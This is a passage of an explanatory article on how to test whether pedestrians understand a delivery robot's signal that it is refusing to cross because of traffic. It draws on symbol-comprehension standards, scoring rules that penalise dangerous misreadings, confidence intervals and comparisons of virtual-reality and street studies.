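| Predicting the next action | "What will it do in the next few seconds?" | "Stay until the car has gone" | "Cross the road" |
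| Responding safely | Watch what the person does | Stops and looks | Steps out or pushes the robot |

Researchers should score separately whether people notice the signal, recognise it as a refusal and can name the reason, because some people fail at each stage. If 90% of people notice the signal, 90% of those recognise a refusal and 90% of those can name the reason, only 73% of the whole group can name it. People can also respond safely without understanding the robot. A pedestrian may stop because they have seen the car, not because of the signal.

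Ratings of liking or trust are easier to collect, but they can be high for a signal that nobody understands. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication* (Rouchitsas and Alm, 2019) reviews an experiment in a car park in which passers-by met a car with a light bar on its roof that signalled that the car was driving itself, approaching or yielding. People could not work out what the light meant, yet most said that such signals were useful in general. Confidence ratings have the same weakness. In the videos of a four-legged robot, a second signal made viewers more confident in their predictions but no more accurate.

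Researchers can measure how well people predict a robot's behaviour, even in a public place. For *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà left a robot unsupervised for 32 hours in the entrance hall of a university building, where it tried to start conversations. People who came up to it saw a picture on its tablet of the moment it had decided whom to address. One group read only what it had decided, a second also read the reason, and a third read the reason and what the robot would otherwise have done. All three groups then predicted what it would do if another person were there. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1. This scoring would suit refusals too, because people who know they don't understand a robot are more likely to keep looking than people who are confident and wrong.

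The group that read the reason averaged 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the group that did not and 0.03 for the group that read the longer explanation. Guessing among the three possible predictions would average −0.33. The paper reports that the reason helped significantly and that the extra sentence cancelled the benefit. But with about 30 people in each group and widely varying individual scores, a simple comparison of these averages would find no significant difference. The experiment is more useful as an example of how to measure understanding than as evidence about which explanation to use.

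### A test for a robot at a kerb

A test of the delivery robot's signal could go as follows:

1. Before the test, decide which answers count as correct and which as dangerous.
2. Recruit people without telling them what the signal means or that the robot may refuse to move. Include older people, people with poor sight or hearing, and people who don't speak the local language well.
3. Assign each person at random to one case. The robot refuses to cross because of a car, has a fault, yields to the person, or refuses with its signal switched off.
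4. Show the case once, at real speed and distance. A person who starts 10 metres from the kerb has about 7 seconds to take it in.
5. Ask what the robot was doing and why. Only then offer a list of answers, including "I don't know".
6. Put a new group of people through the same cases and watch what they do, without asking them anything first.

The open question has to come first because a list of answers would tell people that robots can refuse. Lesch and McDevitt (2002), in *Methodological Issues in Testing Comprehension of Safety Symbols*, also generally recommend open questions, and note that the method, scoring and context all affect how well people seem to understand a symbol. A list may also lack the right answer. In one case, museum visitors saw a robot's "blocked" signal but could not choose "blocked". A list is still useful as a second step, since some people will answer the open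 question with "it was just standing there".

The behavioural test needs new participants because anyone who has just answered questions about the robot will watch it more closely than a passer-by would.

A person who thinks every stationary robot is refusing would score 100% if the test showed only refusals, but 33% if it showed equal numbers of refusals, faults and yielding robots. Researchers should also report the results for each case separately. If 85% of people recognise the refusal, but 70% of those who see the faulty robot also say it is refusing, the signal hardly helps people tell the two apart. The case with the signal switched off shows how much people can work out from the robot's position and the traffic alone.

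Researchers can't send a real speeding car towards participants, so they would have to test the most dangerous cases in virtual reality or on a closed track. On a public pavement, they could check whether people look towards ordinary traffic when the robot warns of it. The robot should not warn of cars that aren't there, because this would teach local people to ignore its warnings.

### Pass marks for symbols and safety signs

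Standards bodies have tested public symbols in a similar way for decades. In the method in ISO's *Graphical symbols* (2014), part of the international standard ISO 9186, each person sees one version of a symbol, with a photograph or phrase showing where it would appear, and writes down what they think it means. If the symbol calls for action, the tester may also ask the person what they should do. The score is the percentage of correct answers, and the organisation that adopts the symbol can set the pass mark. The standard is being revised, and DIN's *Graphical symbols* (2026), a page from the German standards body, lists a draft that was open for comment until 6 November 2026.

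The 2001 edition of ISO 9186 penalised answers that were the opposite of the intended meaning. Rostamzadeh, Abouhossein and colleagues (2023), in *A comparative investigation of machine learning algorithms for predicting safety signs comprehension*, describe the scoring. Judges sort the answers by how likely it is that the person understood the symbol, and then calculate:

score = certain + 0.75 × very probable + 0.5 × probable − opposite

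Each term is a percentage of the answers. Other wrong answers, "don't know" and blanks count as zero.

*Results of the Comprehension Tests on pictograms* (Siebenhandl, Brugger and colleagues, 2007) reports using this method to test road symbols on 604 drivers in Austria, the Czech Republic and Hungary. One symbol meant that the mountain pass ahead was closed. Among 50 Czech drivers, 14% had certainly understood it, 10% very probably and 14% probably, but 16% gave the opposite meaning. The score was therefore 14 + 7.5 + 7 − 16 = 12.5, far below the pass mark of 66 that the researchers took from the 1989 edition. Of the 33 meanings tested, 20 had at least one symbol that passed.

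More than 80% of participants recognised the tunnel in the symbols for a closed tunnel, but many misread the diagonal slash that meant "closed", which on other road signs marks the end of something. A slashed car could be an equally poor symbol for "not moving". Results also varied by country. The better of two symbols for a closed road scored 95.5 in the Czech Republic and 71.5 in Hungary, so a signal that passes in one country may fail in another.

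The American safety-symbol standard, ANSI Z535.3, is stricter. It requires at least 85% of people to answer correctly and allows no more than 5% to show "critical confusion", which Rostamzadeh and colleagues assess by looking for answers with the opposite meaning. They also cite a pass mark of 66.7% from another international standard, ISO 3864. In *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees*, 13 signs (59% of those tested) passed the lower mark, but only five passed both.

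*Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* (1991), a guide to testing the American symbols, acknowledges that some are very unlikely to reach 85% comprehension among the general public. Radiation and lasers, for example, are unfamiliar to many people and hard to draw. The absence of a remote operator's permission is at least as hard to draw, which is another reason to use words for it.

### How far symbol tests suit a moving machine

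The symbol tests are a cheap way to weed out bad icons and text before anyone builds a robot. Their open questions and independent judges would also suit tests of robots and vehicles. Rensselaer's *Consent to Participate in Research*, a form for an American study of consumer-safety symbols, includes another useful question, about what might happen if the person doesn't take the right action. At a kerb, the answer would distinguish a pedestrian who waits out of politeness from one who knows that a car could hit them.

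But a symbol in a booklet stays still, and people can look at it for as long as they like. The test doesn't show whether they would notice it in the street, read it from 10 metres away or understand it in time. It also can't assess movement, or a message that changes when the machine is about to set off. ISO's method even allows testers to explain a colour code on the instruction page, for example that a yellow background means a warning, although bystanders get no instructions.

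Symbol tests also rely on people already knowing about the thing the symbol stands for. Siebenhandl and colleagues tested only people with driving licences, who already knew that roads and tunnels could close. Many bystanders have never considered that a robot might refuse to move, so they may understand every word on its display and still think it is broken.

Scoring also needs to change. The 1991 protocol treats "be careful" as too vague an answer, but a pedestrian who stops and looks around because a robot made them wary is safe, even if they can't name the reason. The 2001 ISO method would count "it's stuck" as an ordinary mistake worth zero because it is not the opposite of "a car is coming", although it could lead someone to push the robot into the road. A test of refusals should penalise every answer that could lead to a dangerous action.

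### What 17 out of 20 shows

Suppose 17 of 20 people correctly say that the robot is refusing because of a car. That is exactly 85%, but another 20 people might well do better or worse. The 95% Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the share of people who would understand in the wider population:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share who answered correctly, n is the number of people tested and z is 1.96, the standard value for 95% confidence. With p = 0.85 and n = 20, the formula becomes (0.946 ± 0.184) ÷ 1.192, which gives a range of 0.64 to 0.95. The true share could therefore be as low as 64%, which is below even the international mark.

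| Correct answers | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 85 of 100 | 85% | 77% to 91% |
| 170 of 200 | 85% | 79% to 89% |
| 92 of 100 | 92% | 85% to 96% |

With only 20 people, even a perfect score would not establish that at least 85% of the public understands the signal. With 100 people, at least 92 would have to answer correctly. These numbers apply to each case, so a study with four cases would need about 400 people. The confidence interval also accounts only for random sampling error. If all the participants were engineering students, testing more of them would not show how well older pedestrians understand the signal.

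### When one dangerous mistake outweighs the average

An average can hide the mistakes that matter most. The next table compares two invented signals for a robot that refuses to cross because of a car. It assumes that people who think the robot is letting them cross will step out, and that people who don't understand the signal will wait and look.

| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 80% |
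| "I don't know" | 2% | 19% |
| "It's letting me cross" | 8% | 1% |
| Score with opposite answers subtracted | 82 | 79 |
| People who step out, per 1,000 | 80 | 10 |

Signal A has the better average and still scores higher when opposite answers count against it, although it would send eight times as many people into the road as Signal B. Signal B would score higher only if each dangerous answer subtracted more than about 1.4 times as many points as a correct answer added. The penalty should be far higher than that, since a dangerous answer could get someone killed. Neither signal would pass under the American marks, because A causes too much critical confusion and too few people understand B.

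A limit of 5% may also be too high for a machine at a roadside, since it would allow 50 dangerous misreadings in every 1,000 encounters. Small studies can't show that a signal meets this limit. If none of 20 people makes a dangerous mistake, the Wilson interval for the true rate still reaches 16%. The upper end falls below 5% only if at least 73 people are tested and none makes such a mistake. With one mistake among 100 people, it is 5.4%. Researchers should therefore report every dangerous answer individually and investigate its cause, instead of just counting it among the 15% of wrong answers that a pass mark allows.

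### Virtual reality, staged cars and street trials

The setting of a test seems to affect its result. Tran and colleagues cite an earlier finding that tests in virtual reality tend to produce clear evidence in favour of external signals, while tests with physical prototypes or with seemingly driverless cars that have a hidden driver give more mixed results.

Two experiments, one with a real car and one in virtual reality, measured how long people took to decide to cross and got different results. According to Rouchitsas and Alm, Clamann and colleagues fitted a real car with a display that showed either its speed or whether people could cross. The display had no effect on how quickly people decided, and most said they had relied on the car's distance and speed. Rouchitsas and Alm's *Corrigendum* (2020) states that people in the virtual-reality study decided faster with every design tested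 than with no signal. The two experiments also used different signals, so the setting may not be the only cause of the difference.

Virtual reality may make a signal seem more effective than it would be on a real street, because nobody can get hurt and the simulation may have less distracting noise, glare and traffic. But the difference could also come from what researchers measure. Tran and colleagues report that much of the most convincing evidence comes from laboratory studies with objective measures, such as reaction time and accuracy, whereas street studies often rely on ratings. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test the same signal with the same measures in both settings.

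Faster decisions are a doubtful measure for refusals, since a good warning should make people wait. One street experiment in the review included a message closer to a refusal. A car that people believed to be driverless carried boards reading "Please go" or "Stop", with matching pictures and sounds. Pedestrians were more hesitant when the car told them to stop than when it gave no signal. This shows that people may heed a car's instruction, but not that they know why the car gave it. Rouchitsas and Alm advise caution because the participants were whoever happened to walk past. Such people are close to ideal for a test of bystanders, although those in a hurry will probably decline an interview.

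### First and later encounters

A participant who has crossed in front of the same car dozens of times is no longer an untrained bystander. Researchers should report the first encounter separately and ask whether people have encountered the machine before. In the university entrance hall study, the researchers excluded 23 of the 115 people who took the test because they had already used the robot.

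Later encounters need separate tests, because people may learn what a signal means, stop noticing it or come to depend on it. Rouchitsas and Alm describe a laboratory experiment using a car with a green light on its front that came on when the car slowed down. People noticed the slowing faster with the light, but once they were used to it, they took longer to notice when a car without the light was slowing. Similarly, people who are used to warnings from one company's robots might be slower to notice a danger beside another company's robot that gives none. Testers could bring people back after a few weeks and include a robot that gives no signal.

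There is little evidence on these effects. Only 13 of the 620 publications that Tran and colleagues reviewed deal with how familiar, new or common the signals are, and the reviewers call for longer studies.

### Why reviewers could not pool the results

Tran and colleagues considered a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically, but decided it would be misleading. Studies used the same name for different measures. For example, one study might measure "understanding" by counting correct answers to an open question and another by asking people how clear they found the signal, so an average of the two would have no clear meaning. The settings also ranged from virtual reality to real roads, and some studies left out the size of the effects or reported only what people had said.

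Researchers could make future results easier to combine by publishing how many people gave each kind of answer at their first encounter, along with the distance, the speed and anything they had told participants beforehand. Combining counts would be especially useful for studying dangerous mistakes. If a signal misleads one person in 100, researchers testing 100 people have about a 37% chance of seeing no such mistake, so only the combined counts from several studies are likely to show which of two signals is safer.
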